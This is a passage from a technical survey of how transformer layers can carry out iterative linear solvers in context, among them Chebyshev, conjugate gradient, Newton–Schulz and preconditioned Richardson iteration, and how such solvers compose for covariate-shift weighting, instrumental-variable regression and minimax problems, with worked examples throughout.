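The best step sizes come from the Chebyshev polynomials, which stay as small as possible on an interval for their degree. For two layers, the step sizes are 1/85.5 and 1/15.5. At the eigenvalue μ = 100, the longer step multiplies the error by −5.45 and the shorter one by −0.17, for a combined factor of 0.92. The largest factor for any eigenvalue between 1 and 100 is 0.925. Two equal steps of 2/101 leave a factor of 0.961 at both ends.

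The advantage grows with depth. After k Chebyshev steps, the error factor is at most

$$
2\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\right)^k=2\left(\frac{9}{11}\right)^k .
$$

It falls below 1/1000 once k reaches ln 2000 / ln(11/9) ≈ 37.9, so 38 layers are enough instead of 346. No sequence of 37 fixed step sizes gets below 1/1000 for every eigenvalue in the interval.

In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) give weights that make linear attention carry out Chebyshev iteration. For noiseless prompts, this takes a depth of order √κ ln(1/ε). They also prove that a depth of order √κ is necessary when the layers leave the inputs unchanged, whether the attention is linear or ReLU, even if each layer has a matrix of step sizes. With fewer layers, the prediction for some prompt in the class is off by at least half the true value.

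The proof that the layers are necessary works by rescaling the examples. Multiplying all the example inputs and labels by γ leaves w* unchanged but multiplies A and b by γ². A single gradient step from zero then gives a prediction γ² times as large, so the prediction can be right at only one scale. With L layers of linear attention, the prediction is a polynomial in γ that equals zero at γ = 0, and such a polynomial can't stay near a constant over a long interval. Gatmiry and colleagues show that for every prompt, some γ between 1 and 36L² makes the prediction wrong by at least a quarter.

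### Conjugate gradient and Newton–Schulz

Conjugate gradient chooses its polynomial separately for each prompt. It keeps the estimate w, the residual r = b − Aw and a search direction p, which starts out equal to r. One step computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\eta&=\frac{r^\top r}{p^\top Ap}, & w&\leftarrow w+\eta p,\\
r'&=r-\eta Ap, & p&\leftarrow r'+\frac{r'^\top r'}{r^\top r}\,p,
\end{aligned}
$$

and then r′ replaces r. Among all points in the Krylov subspace, the result has the smallest error, as measured by the square root of $(w-w^*)^\top A(w-w^*)$. For least squares, this is the root-mean-square difference between the fitted values of w and w* on the examples.

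The Chebyshev polynomial is one of the candidates, so conjugate gradient satisfies the same bound and needs at most 38 steps for κ = 100. It often needs fewer. If A has only three distinct eigenvalues, three steps are enough, and in exact arithmetic d steps always suffice.

This flexibility requires extra width and depth in a transformer. Every column has to hold the vectors w, r and p (3d numbers) and a few scalars. A linear attention head can compute Ap in the same way as a gradient, but the step sizes are quotients of inner products. MLPs can approximate these within each column, because all the vectors are already there. The inner product, the quotient and the rescaled vectors have to be computed in order, so a direct layout uses about six layers per step, only one of which needs attention. Chebyshev iteration uses one layer per step, so conjugate gradient saves depth only if it finishes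 in less than about a sixth as many steps.

Newton–Schulz iteration works on the inverse of A instead. It improves an estimate Z of that inverse by

$$
Z\leftarrow 2Z-ZAZ .
$$

The report's first example was the equation 14w = 28. If the first guess for 1/14 is 0.05, the next two are 0.065 and 0.07085. Multiplying these three guesses by 28 gives slopes of 1.4, 1.82 and 1.984, and one more step gives 1.9999. Each step squares the relative error, which falls from 0.3 to 0.09, 0.0081 and then 0.00007.

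The same happens for matrices, because each step replaces I − AZ by its square. With the starting guess Z = (2/101)I, the error factor after k steps is $(99/101)^{2^k}$. Getting below 1/1000 requires $2^k\ge 345.4$, and since 2⁸ = 256 and 2⁹ = 512, nine steps are enough. They give exactly the same estimate as 512 Richardson steps from zero.

Z has d² entries, but no column has to store them. It is enough if column i holds the vector $z_i=Zx_i$, since a Newton–Schulz step changes this vector to

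$$
2z_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N z_j\,(x_j^\top z_i).
$$

A linear attention head computes the sum, using $x_j^\top z_i$ as the score and $z_j$ as the value. The head subtracts half the sum from $z_i$, and the MLP doubles the result. A final head computes the prediction as the average of $y_j\,(x_j^\top z_q)$ over the examples, where $z_q$ is the query's vector. All Newton–Schulz layers can share the same weights, but Chebyshev layers need different step sizes.

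| Solver | Steps for κ = 100, thousandfold reduction | Layers per step | Working numbers per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, best fixed step | 346 | 1 | d |
| Chebyshev iteration | 38 | 1 | d |
| Conjugate gradient | at most 38 | about 6 | 3d and a few scalars |
| Newton–Schulz | 9 | 1 | d |

Newton–Schulz avoids the √κ limit because its layers change the vectors that later layers multiply together. Each new $z_i$ contains a product of two old ones, so the polynomial's degree roughly doubles with every layer instead of growing by one. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that linear or ReLU attention with unrestricted weights still needs a depth of order log κ. They credit Fu and colleagues with a matching construction that takes one Newton step per attention head. Fu and colleagues also look for Newton-like convergence in trained transformers.

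### Preconditioning

A preconditioner is a matrix P that turns Aw = b into PAw = Pb, a system with the same solution and, if P is well chosen, a lower condition number. Richardson iteration on the new system is

$$
w\leftarrow w+\eta P(b-Aw).
$$

If A is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, a diagonal P with entries 1 and 1/100 makes PA the identity, and one step with η = 1 solves the system. In a transformer, a fixed P adds no layers or rows, because it is the matrix of step sizes from the previous section.

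Such a P helps with some prompts and hurts with others. If the two diagonal entries of A are swapped in the next prompt, PA has diagonal entries 100 and 1/100, so multiplying by P raises the condition number from 100 to 10,000.

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, find that when the inputs in all prompts have the same covariance, adding layers to a deep linear attention model helps only if the context is limited. When each prompt has a randomly rotated covariance, additional layers bring large improvements even with unlimited context.

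Short contexts need more layers because A is an average over the examples, and its eigenvalues spread out when there are fewer of them to average. For 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs with identity covariance, 2,000 examples give eigenvalues roughly between 0.8 and 1.2, so κ is about 1.5. With 40 examples, the eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9, and κ is about 34. The directions of the small eigenvalues differ from prompt to prompt, so a fixed preconditioner can't correct for them.

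### Linear attention on dynamical systems

The inputs in a time series also depend on each other. In a linear dynamical system, each hidden state is a matrix times the previous state, plus noise. The observer may see only one noisy number per step. A common way to predict the next number is to regress each observation on the previous s observations. With s = 2, the sequence 1, 3, 4, 6 gives the examples ((1, 3), 4) and ((3, 4), 6) and the query (4, 6).

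*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) studies a simpler case, in which the transformer receives the states themselves. It proves that with depth logarithmic in the sequence length T, the error goes to zero quickly as T grows. Logarithmic depth is plausible because a solver's error shrinks geometrically with depth, while the estimation error falls only as a power of T. The paper also proves a lower bound on the error of a single linear attention layer, but leaves open whether a larger constant depth would be enough.

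In *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026) study the best single layer for systems with a hidden state and noisy observations. For s = 1, they prove that a layer with the best weights performs one gradient descent step from zero on the regression loss. The proof assumes, among other things, that the distribution of system matrices is symmetric around zero.

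For larger windows they have no such proof. They trained single linear attention layers on sequences of 30 observations from systems with five-dimensional states. For even s, the weights they found correspond to a predictor of the form

$$
w=PAq+\xi_1Pb+\xi_2\,p ,
$$

where pretraining fixes the matrix P, the vectors q and p and the number ξ₁, while ξ₂ depends on the prompt. Two steps of conjugate gradient preconditioned by P would give

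$$
w=\tau_1PAPb+\tau_2Pb ,
$$

where τ₁ and τ₂ depend on the prompt. A single layer can produce both Pb and a term with A because its labels sit in the same columns as its inputs, so the product of the data matrix with its transpose contains both A and b.

Both formulas contain the term Pb, and their first terms would also match, up to scale, if q pointed along Pb. Vladarean and colleagues tested this for s = 4 by computing the cosine between PAq and PAPb, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way. It was 0.88 in one family of systems and 0.93 in another. The extra vector p has no counterpart in conjugate gradient. In a further test, it acted as a correction that reduces the residual, as in the related augmented Krylov methods.

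The resemblance to conjugate gradient holds on average but may not hold for individual prompts. For the cosine test, Vladarean and colleagues replaced A and b with their averages over 16,000 sequences. In conjugate gradient, the second direction depends on each prompt's b, whereas q is the same for all prompts. The trained layer may have learned a typical second direction, which takes less computation than finding one for each prompt. Vladarean and colleagues call the tests preliminary.

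### Softmax attention as a preconditioner

A preconditioner can also depend on the prompt, and softmax attention supplies one automatically. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, use it for kernel ridge regression, which predicts

$$
\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,k(x_i,x_q),\qquad\text{where}\qquad (K+\lambda I)\,w=y .
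$$

K is the N × N matrix of similarities $k(x_i,x_j)$, where k is the Gaussian kernel from the previous section. Each example now has one unknown, so column i stores the single number $w_i$ instead of a copy of the whole vector.

Let the attention score between columns i and j be minus the squared distance between their inputs, divided by 2ν². If the value is $w_j$, the softmax head returns the average of the $w_j$, weighted by similarity to $x_i$. In matrix form, these averages are $D^{-1}Kw$, where D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of K. This is part of Richardson iteration on the system preconditioned by $D^{-1}$,

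$$
w\leftarrow w+\eta\left(D^{-1}y-D^{-1}Kw-\lambda D^{-1}w\right).
$$

The other two terms, $y_i/D_{ii}$ and $\lambda w_i/D_{ii}$, involve only numbers that belong to column i, so MLPs can approximate them.

The row sum $D_{ii}$ is harder to get, because the softmax divides it out. Yan and colleagues recover it by adding a dummy token whose attention score is 0 for every column. If the dummy has value 1 and the examples have value 0, the head returns $1/(1+D_{ii})$. For two examples with similarity 0.5, each row sum is 1.5 and the head returns 0.4. An MLP then approximates $t/(1-t)$, which turns 0.4 into 0.667, or 1/1.5.

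The theorem assumes bounded inputs and labels, a Gaussian kernel, a penalty λ = λ₀N with λ₀ fixed, and a sufficiently small step size η. For ε below a constant c < 1, it gives a transformer with one head per layer whose prediction is within Cε of exact kernel ridge regression. The construction uses 2L + 5 layers, some of them with idle attention, where

$$
L=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{-\ln\big(1-\eta\lambda_0(1-c)\big)}\right\rceil .
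$$

Three layers prepare the row sums, each Richardson step takes two layers, and the last two read out the prediction. The MLPs have width of order $\sqrt{N/\varepsilon}$. The constant C doesn't depend on N, but the weights do, so a different prompt length requires a different transformer.

Logarithmic depth can still mean many layers. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, prompts have up to 40 examples and the noise has standard deviation 0.05. The matching penalty is λ = 0.0025, so λ₀ is 0.0000625, and the formula gives more than 110,000 steps at ε = 0.001. Yet a trained transformer with 12 layers came close to the accuracy of exact kernel ridge regression. The bound covers the direction in the space of w that converges most slowly, where K may be nearly zero. Errors in that direction hardly affect the prediction, so many fewer steps can be enough in practice.

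Yan and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on random smooth functions of five variables. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the internal vectors to a prediction, then compared the prediction errors with those of four solvers after each step. Preconditioned Richardson iteration matched best. From layer 2 to layer 10, the best-matching Richardson step rose almost linearly with the layer number (R² = 0.976). Conjugate gradient converged within a few steps, and gradient descent converged too slowly to match.

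The match weakened when linear attention replaced softmax or when the functions came from a different kernel, as expected if the row sums matter. When the noise in the test prompts changed, the models behaved as if λ were fixed at the training noise level rather than estimated from the prompt.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the transformer resembles a solver of linear systems more than an optimiser of a loss, but that contrast depends on which loss is chosen. Their gradient descent baseline minimises a loss whose gradient contains an extra factor of K, which roughly squares the condition number, so κ = 100 becomes 10,000. Richardson iteration on the kernel system is also gradient descent, on the function ½wᵀ(K + λI)w − yᵀw. Both descriptions therefore fit the experiment, which is evidence about which system the layers work on and how fast they converge.

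### Finite precision and fixed depth

The layer counts so far assume exact arithmetic. Rounding the entries of A and b by a relative amount u can change the solution by a relative amount of about κu. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, rounds by up to 0.4%. With κ = 100, the solution may therefore be off by 40%, and more layers won't help. Using 32-bit numbers reduces this error to less than 0.001%.

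The order of the steps also affects rounding error. Among the 38 Chebyshev step sizes for κ = 100, the longest multiplies the error at μ = 100 by about −95. Several long steps in a row make the numbers grow enormously before the short steps shrink them, and rounding errors grow with them. Mixing long and short steps avoids most of this growth.

Theorists of computation also ask what a transformer of fixed depth can do as prompts get longer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if every number inside it has on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of tokens. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can count how many inputs are on. The circuits for different n must also follow a common, easily computed pattern. The circuit depth stays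 constant as n grows because attention handles all tokens in parallel.

More precision doesn't lift the limit. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proves it for softmax transformers whose numbers have polynomially many bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal list linear systems among the problems these transformers can't solve perfectly. Their argument assumes that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and that linear systems are P-complete, meaning as hard as anything in P. But the P-complete problem is to find a solution of Ax = b *with no negative entries*, which is a form of linear programming. Circuits of depth log² n can solve linear systems without that condition, so the unrestricted problem is unlikely to be P-complete.

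The conclusion holds for ordinary linear systems under the stronger assumption that TC⁰ also differs from a class called NC¹. Chiang's example of a problem as hard as any in NC¹ is deciding whether a formula such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) is true. A linear system can encode this problem. The formula can be drawn as a network of one-way links, where "and" puts two parts in series, "or" puts two parts in parallel, and a link is present only where a 0 or 1, after any negation, is true. In the example, the first branch has no links and the second has both of its links, so one route runs through the network and the formula is true.

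Let $w_i$ be the number of routes from point $i$ to the exit. It equals 1 at the exit, and at every other point it is the sum of $w_j$ over the points $j$ that $i$ links to. These equations are linear, and their exact solution shows whether there is a route from the entrance. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve every linear system exactly, it could therefore evaluate every such formula, and TC⁰ would equal NC¹.

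Chiang treats the difference between the two classes as a common assumption, not a theorem. Proving that they differ would make the limit on linear systems unconditional, but if they were proved equal, this argument for the limit would no longer hold.

The limit is consistent with the constructions above, which fix κ and accept a small error. The systems that encode long formulas can have condition numbers that grow with their size. For a simple chain of 1,000 points, the least-squares matrix has κ of about 1.6 million. Reducing the error a thousandfold would take about 5.6 million steps of gradient descent or 23 steps of Newton–Schulz. The number of Newton–Schulz steps would also have to grow with the length of the chain, though only logarithmically.

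Merrill and Sabharwal add that their result applies to sufficiently long inputs, so a practical transformer may still solve small systems. The result also covers only a single pass through the layers, so it doesn't apply to a language model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back, because each new token gives the model another pass.

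## How can the result of one linear solve feed a second?

In the systems so far, the matrix and the right-hand side came straight from the prompt. Many statistical methods solve two systems in sequence and use the solution of the first to help define the second. A transformer can do the same if the layers that perform the first solve store the result in the token vectors, where later layers can use it.

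### Learning about one population from another

Suppose a hospital has labelled records of young patients and wants predictions for older patients, whose records have no labels yet. The young patients are the source and the older patients are the target. Statisticians call the difference between the two groups covariate shift if the inputs are distributed differently but the distribution of labels for a given input is the same in both.

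The usual remedy is to give each source example a weight equal to the density ratio

$$
q(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},
$$

which is how much likelier the input is under the target distribution $p_T$ than under the source distribution $p_S$. Since $q\,p_S=p_T$, the weighted average loss over the source equals the plain average loss over the target. This requires that every input found in the target can also occur in the source. The weights matter most when the model is too simple to fit the true function everywhere, because they shift its accuracy towards the inputs that are common in the target.

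Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing works poorly, because, as *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) points out, the division magnifies the estimation errors. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, fit the ratio directly. They write it as a weighted sum of J features, $\hat q(x)=\alpha^\top\phi(x)$, and minimise its squared error over the source distribution:

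$$
\frac12\int(\hat q-q)^2p_S\,dx=\frac12\int\hat q^2\,p_S\,dx-\int\hat q\,p_T\,dx+\text{constant}.
$$

The unknown q has dropped out of every term that depends on α. What remains are two averages, one over the source and one over the target, and the prompt contains samples of both. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖α‖², the minimum satisfies

$$
(\Psi+\lambda I)\,\alpha=\psi,\qquad \Psi=\frac1n\sum_{\text{source}}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top,\qquad \psi=\frac1{n'}\sum_{\text{target}}\phi(x_j),
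$$

for n source and n′ target inputs. This method is uLSIF, short for unconstrained least-squares importance fitting. It is ridge regression with ψ in place of the term that contains the labels.

For a small case, take the source examples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), the target inputs 1 and 2, the features 1 and x, and λ = 0. The system is

$$
\alpha_1+\alpha_2=1,\qquad \alpha_1+\tfrac53\alpha_2=\tfrac32,
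$$

so α = (¼, ¾), and the three source examples get weights of ¼, 1 and 7/4. The true ratios are 0, 3/2 and 3/2, which no straight line can match. A second linear solve then fits a weighted line to the labels:

| Weights at x = 0, 1, 2 | Fitted line | Mean squared error on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2x − 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ¼, 1, 7/4 (uLSIF) | 2.4x − 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 0, 3/2, 3/2 (true ratio) | 3x − 2 | 0 |

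The features are usually Gaussian kernels centred on target inputs, because the ratio tends to be large where those inputs are dense. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, tested uLSIF on two normal distributions whose means were one unit apart. As they raised the dimension from 1 to 20, the error from dividing two density estimates increased sharply, while uLSIF stayed far more accurate. It was about as accurate as a method based on logistic regression, and 5 to 10 times faster, including the time to choose settings.

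### Four heads for the density ratio

Hataya and colleagues construct a transformer that carries out both solves. One layer computes the features, $L_1$ layers estimate α by gradient descent, and $L_2$ layers fit the weighted predictor $w^\top\phi(x)$. Each column needs 3J entries for φ(x), α and w, in addition to the original input, label and two markers. The marker $t_j$ is 1 only for source tokens, while $s_j$ is 1 for source and target tokens but 0 for the query.

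A gradient step on α is

$$
\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\eta\,(\Psi\alpha-\psi+\lambda\alpha),
$$

and four ReLU heads supply its three terms:

| Head | Score for token j | Tokens that count | Contribution to α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $\pm\alpha^\top\phi(x_j)$, masked by $t_j$ | source | −ηΨα |
| 3 | $s_j-t_j$ | target | +ηψ |
| 4 | $s_j$ | source and target | −ηλα |

Heads 1 and 2 use φ(x_j) as their value, with opposite signs, so together they recover a linear score. (The printed formulas give both values the same sign, which would produce the score's absolute value, but the next line of the proof has the correct signs.) Head 3 also uses φ(x_j) as its value. Head 4 uses the copy of α in each column, and averaging these identical copies gives α.

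In the example, let η = 0.6 and start from α = 0. Only head 3 contributes to the first step, which gives α = (0.6, 0.9). In the next step, heads 1 and 2 subtract (0.9, 1.26) and head 3 again adds (0.6, 0.9), so α becomes (0.3, 0.54). The target inputs affect the prediction only through head 3. Replacing the target inputs 1 and 2 with 1.5 and 1.5 would not change the prediction, because with these two features ψ depends only on the mean of the target inputs.

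The layers for w work like the gradient steps for general losses, except that they multiply each example's loss derivative by $\hat q(x_j)$. For squared error, two ReLU heads are no longer enough, because the weighted derivative $\hat q(x_j)\,(w^\top\phi(x_j)-y_j)$ is a product, which ReLU heads can only approximate. Alternatively, an MLP could approximate $\hat q(x_j)\phi(x_j)$ once and store it in J extra rows, and two heads per layer would then be enough again.

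The ratio and the predictor use the same features. Richer features improve the estimate of the ratio, but they also help the predictor fit well everywhere, so the weighting helps less.

### What the theorem leaves open

Hataya and colleagues list the approximation of inverse matrices among their contributions, but their proof uses $L_1$ steps of gradient descent and contains no inverse. These steps come close to the solution of the uLSIF system only if $L_1$ is large enough, and the theorem sets no minimum for $L_1$.

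In the example, a single step from zero makes α proportional to ψ whatever the step size, and the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2.5 : 4 instead of 1 : 4 : 7. The layers for w then converge to the wrong line, 2.26x − 0.70. At x = 2 this line predicts 3.82, whereas the uLSIF weights lead to 3.87, and adding more w layers does not close the gap. The theorem bounds $L_2$ only from above, to limit the build-up of approximation errors, so its conclusion needs the added assumption that both loops run long enough to converge.

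That may take many layers. Gaussian kernels with nearby centres are nearly redundant, so Ψ can have eigenvalues close to zero, and then λ determines the condition number. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and λ = 0.01, κ is about 101. As in the previous section's comparison of solvers, gradient descent then needs about 350 steps and Newton–Schulz needs nine. Hataya and colleagues nevertheless consider gradient descent more efficient "in the sense of layer size" than using an inverse.

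A further gap concerns the sign of the weights. A density ratio is never negative, and Hataya and colleagues define α with a positivity constraint, but their gradient steps don't enforce it. If both target inputs in the example are 2, the solution is α = (−½, 3/2), and the source examples get weights of −½, 1 and 5/2. The matrix for the weighted line is then

$$
\begin{bmatrix}3&6\\6&11\end{bmatrix},
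$$

whose determinant is −3. The weighted loss has no minimum, because it falls forever in some direction, and gradient descent on w diverges. The theorem excludes such prompts by assuming that a minimiser of bounded length exists, but nothing in the α layers makes this assumption true.

Versions of uLSIF handle negative values differently. Kanamori and colleagues set negative coefficients to zero after the solve, while *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) sets negative values of the fitted ratio to zero, using max(αᵀφ(x), 0). The difference can be large. If every input in the original example is larger by 1, the weights are still ¼, 1 and 7/4, but α becomes (−½, ¾). Clipping the ratio at zero leaves these weights unchanged, whereas setting the negative coefficient to zero changes their proportions from 1 : 4 : 7 to 1 : 2 : 3. Clipping the ratio also suits the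 transformer, because the w heads can approximate the loss derivative times max(αᵀφ(x), 0) without extra layers.

### Regression with an instrument

Comparing mothers of two with mothers of three may give a misleading estimate of how much less a mother works after having another child, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect both family size and work. This problem, called confounding, biases ordinary least squares even with unlimited data.

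An instrument, a variable that influences x but is related to y only through x, gets around the problem. For example, parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and the sexes of the children are close to random, so whether the first two match can serve as an instrument for the number of children. Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2025), in *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, use this instrument on 6,421 records from Alabama. Ordinary least squares gives a drop of 2.3% of a working year per additional child, while the estimate with the instrument is a drop of 8.9%, or between four and five weeks.

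In general, the model is

$$
y=\beta^\top x+\varepsilon_1,\qquad x=\Theta^\top z+\varepsilon_2,
$$

where z is the instrument and the two noise terms are correlated with each other but not with z. Two-stage least squares regresses x on z, which gives an estimate $\hat\Theta$ and fitted values $\hat x=\hat\Theta^\top z$. It then regresses y on $\hat x$. The fitted values vary only with the instrument, so they are largely free of the confounding.

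Four examples show the effect. The confounder u is hidden from the learner, and the true slope is 1:

| z | u | x = z + u | y = x + 2u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Ordinary least squares divides the sum of xy, 16, by the sum of x², 8, giving a slope of 2. Regressing x on z gives $\hat\Theta$ = 4/4 = 1, so $\hat x$ = z. Regressing y on $\hat x$ then gives 4/4 = 1, the true slope.

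### Two gradient updates in one block

Liang and colleagues replace the two regressions with the updates

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Theta&\leftarrow\Theta-\eta_\Theta\sum_j z_j\,(z_j^\top\Theta-x_j^\top),\\
\beta&\leftarrow\beta-\eta_\beta\sum_j\hat x_j\,(\hat x_j^\top\beta-y_j),\qquad \hat x_j=\Theta^\top z_j .
\end{aligned}
$$

They describe this as an inner and an outer loop, but the inner loop doesn't run to completion at each outer step. Both estimates advance by one step at a time, and β follows a regression that changes as Θ improves. In the four-example case, with both step sizes equal to 1/8, the estimates develop like this:

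| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Θ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| β | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Each step takes two attention-only layers. If x has p coordinates and z has q, the first layer uses 2p heads to recompute $\hat x$ in every column, and the second uses 2p heads to update Θ and two more to update β. A final layer computes the prediction, so L steps take 2L + 1 layers. Every step uses the same weights, so a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same block repeatedly, can run the steps. Each column has qp + 3p + q + 3 entries, and most of them are usually for Θ.

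Liang and colleagues prove that the error in β shrinks like $\Lambda^t$ after t steps, where Λ is the larger of two convergence factors, one for Θ and one for β with Θ already at its final value. Their proof bounds one of the error terms by a sum that doesn't go to zero. The theorem still holds because the residuals of the final regression are orthogonal to its fitted values, so all that remains of that term is proportional to the error in Θ, which shrinks. If the two factors are equal, as in the table above, the error in β can shrink more slowly, like $t\Lambda^t$.

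### What composition costs

For one simulated dataset, Liang and colleagues report step sizes that give a factor of 0.82 for Θ and 0.87 for β. Ignoring constants, a thousandfold reduction then takes 35 steps for Θ and 50 for β, and the depth depends on how the layers schedule them:

| Schedule | Layers |
|---|---|
| All Θ steps, then $\hat x$, then all β steps, then the prediction | 35 + 1 + 50 + 1 = 87 |
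| Both updates in each two-layer block, then the prediction | 2·50 + 1 = 101 |
| Both updates in every layer, then the prediction | 51 + 1 = 52 |

Liang and colleagues argue that running the regressions one after the other would need significantly more layers. The layer count doesn't support this claim, because a separate Θ step or β step needs only one layer. The advantage of their design is instead that it can reuse a single block throughout.

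The last schedule is a variation on theirs. Each layer updates β using the previous layer's $\hat x$, while other heads compute the new $\hat x$ and Θ. This delays β by one layer and raises the number of heads to 4p + 2. Hataya and colleagues' layers could overlap in the same way, with every layer improving both α and w. The depth of a composition then depends mainly on its slower part instead of on the sum of the parts' depths.

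The second solve still depends on the first when the two overlap. If Θ stops at 0.8 in the four-example case, β converges to 1/0.8 = 1.25, so a 20% error in Θ becomes a 25% error in β. Importance weighting is less sensitive to errors in one respect, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the fitted line. Only errors in their relative sizes matter.

The second solve can also be worse conditioned than the first. The matrix in the β regression is $\hat\Theta^\top Z^\top Z\hat\Theta$, where the rows of Z are the instruments. Its condition number κ can be as large as that of $Z^\top Z$ times the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of $\hat\Theta$. If $Z^\top Z$ has κ = 10 and that ratio is 3, the β regression can have κ = 90. A weak instrument, which has little influence on x, also slows convergence. Halving $\hat\Theta$ divides the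 curvature of the β loss by four, so with a fixed step size β takes roughly four times as many steps to converge.

More layers can't correct errors that come from having too little data. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) derives how the estimated ratio's accuracy limits that of the final regression, assuming the number of unlabelled inputs grows polynomially with the number of labelled ones. Kanamori and colleagues' convergence theorem for uLSIF assumes that the number of target inputs grows faster than the square of the number of source inputs. These are sufficient conditions, and smaller samples may work well, but a transformer has to fit all these inputs into its prompt.

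### A trained model on the instrument task

Liang and colleagues trained a looped GPT-2-style model sized to match their construction. For p = 5 and q = 10, the construction needs 78 rows and at most 12 heads, and the model had 80 rows and 12 heads. It passed its vectors through a two-layer block ten times. The prompts held up to 50 confounded examples, but the query was not confounded. This matters because ordinary least squares can predict a confounded query better than the true coefficients would. In the four-example case, x = 2 comes with y = 4, which a slope of 2 predicts correctly and the true slope of 1 does not.

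With 20 to 50 examples, the model came close to two-stage least squares, and both did better than ordinary least squares. The model probably didn't follow the construction exactly, because ten steps that each multiply the error by 0.87 would still leave about a quarter of the initial error.

The model also outperformed two-stage least squares when the instruments were weak, when they acted on x only through their squares, and when there were only three instruments for five variables. Liang and colleagues suspect that two-stage least squares falls short of the best possible predictor and that training closes the gap. The gap probably arises partly because pretraining exposed the model to the distribution of the coefficients, which two-stage least squares does not use. Two-stage least squares is also easy to beat when the instruments act through their squares, because z and z² are uncorrelated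 for Gaussian instruments with mean zero, so a linear regression of x on z explains almost none of the variation in x.

Liang and colleagues gave the model 500 random samples of 50 mothers each from the Alabama records. Its median estimate was that each child reduced a mother's work by 9.1% of a working year, close to the 8.9% that two-stage least squares gives on all the records.

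## How can layers pursue a minimax objective?

A minimax problem with a quadratic objective reduces to a linear solve. Let w be the minimising variable and v the maximising one, and let

$$
f(w,v)=\tfrac12 w^\top Pw+w^\top Bv-\tfrac12 v^\top Qv-a^\top w+c^\top v ,
$$

where P and Q are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. At a saddle point both gradients are zero, which gives

$$
\begin{bmatrix}P&B\\-B^\top&Q\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}w\\v\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}a\\c\end{bmatrix}.
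$$

The simplest iterative method is gradient descent-ascent, which steps down the gradient in w and up the gradient in v at the same time. Stack w and v into one vector s, and call the block matrix M and the right-hand side h. The method is then

$$
s\leftarrow s+\eta\,(h-Ms),
$$

which is Richardson iteration again. But M is not symmetric unless B = 0, so its eigenvalues can be complex, and the condition number no longer predicts the number of steps. The error factors are still 1 − ημ, so the method converges only if |1 − ημ| < 1 for every eigenvalue μ.

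### Two-stage least squares as a game

Two-stage least squares, the instrument method from the previous section, is the solution of such a problem. With the instruments as the rows of Z, it solves

$$
\min_w\max_v\; v^\top Z^\top(y-Xw)-\tfrac12 v^\top Z^\top Zv .
$$

At the true coefficients, the residuals y − Xw are unrelated to the instruments apart from sampling noise. Maximising over v finds the combination of instruments that best tracks the residuals, and minimising over w removes as much of that relationship as possible. The last term keeps v finite.

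For a given w, the best v is $(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top(y-Xw)$, the coefficients from regressing the residuals on the instruments. Substituting this v into the objective gives ½‖ŷ − X̂w‖², where ŷ and X̂ are the fitted values from regressing y and X on the instruments. The w that minimises this is the two-stage least squares estimate.

In *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020) replace the linear functions of x and z with much more general ones, such as neural networks. They describe the problem as a zero-sum game between a modeller and an adversary. With linear functions, one of their estimators has the objective above without the factor ½ in the penalty. Dropping this factor halves v and leaves w unchanged.

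In the previous section's four-example case, the sums of z², zx and zy are all 4, so the objective is v(4 − 4w) − 2v². Its saddle point is w = 1, v = 0. Gradient descent-ascent with a step size of 1/8 gives

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.24 |

The estimates spiral into the saddle point, so w is only passing through 1 at step 4. The eigenvalues of M are 2 ± 3.46i, and the distance to the saddle point shrinks by a factor of about 0.87 per step in the long run.

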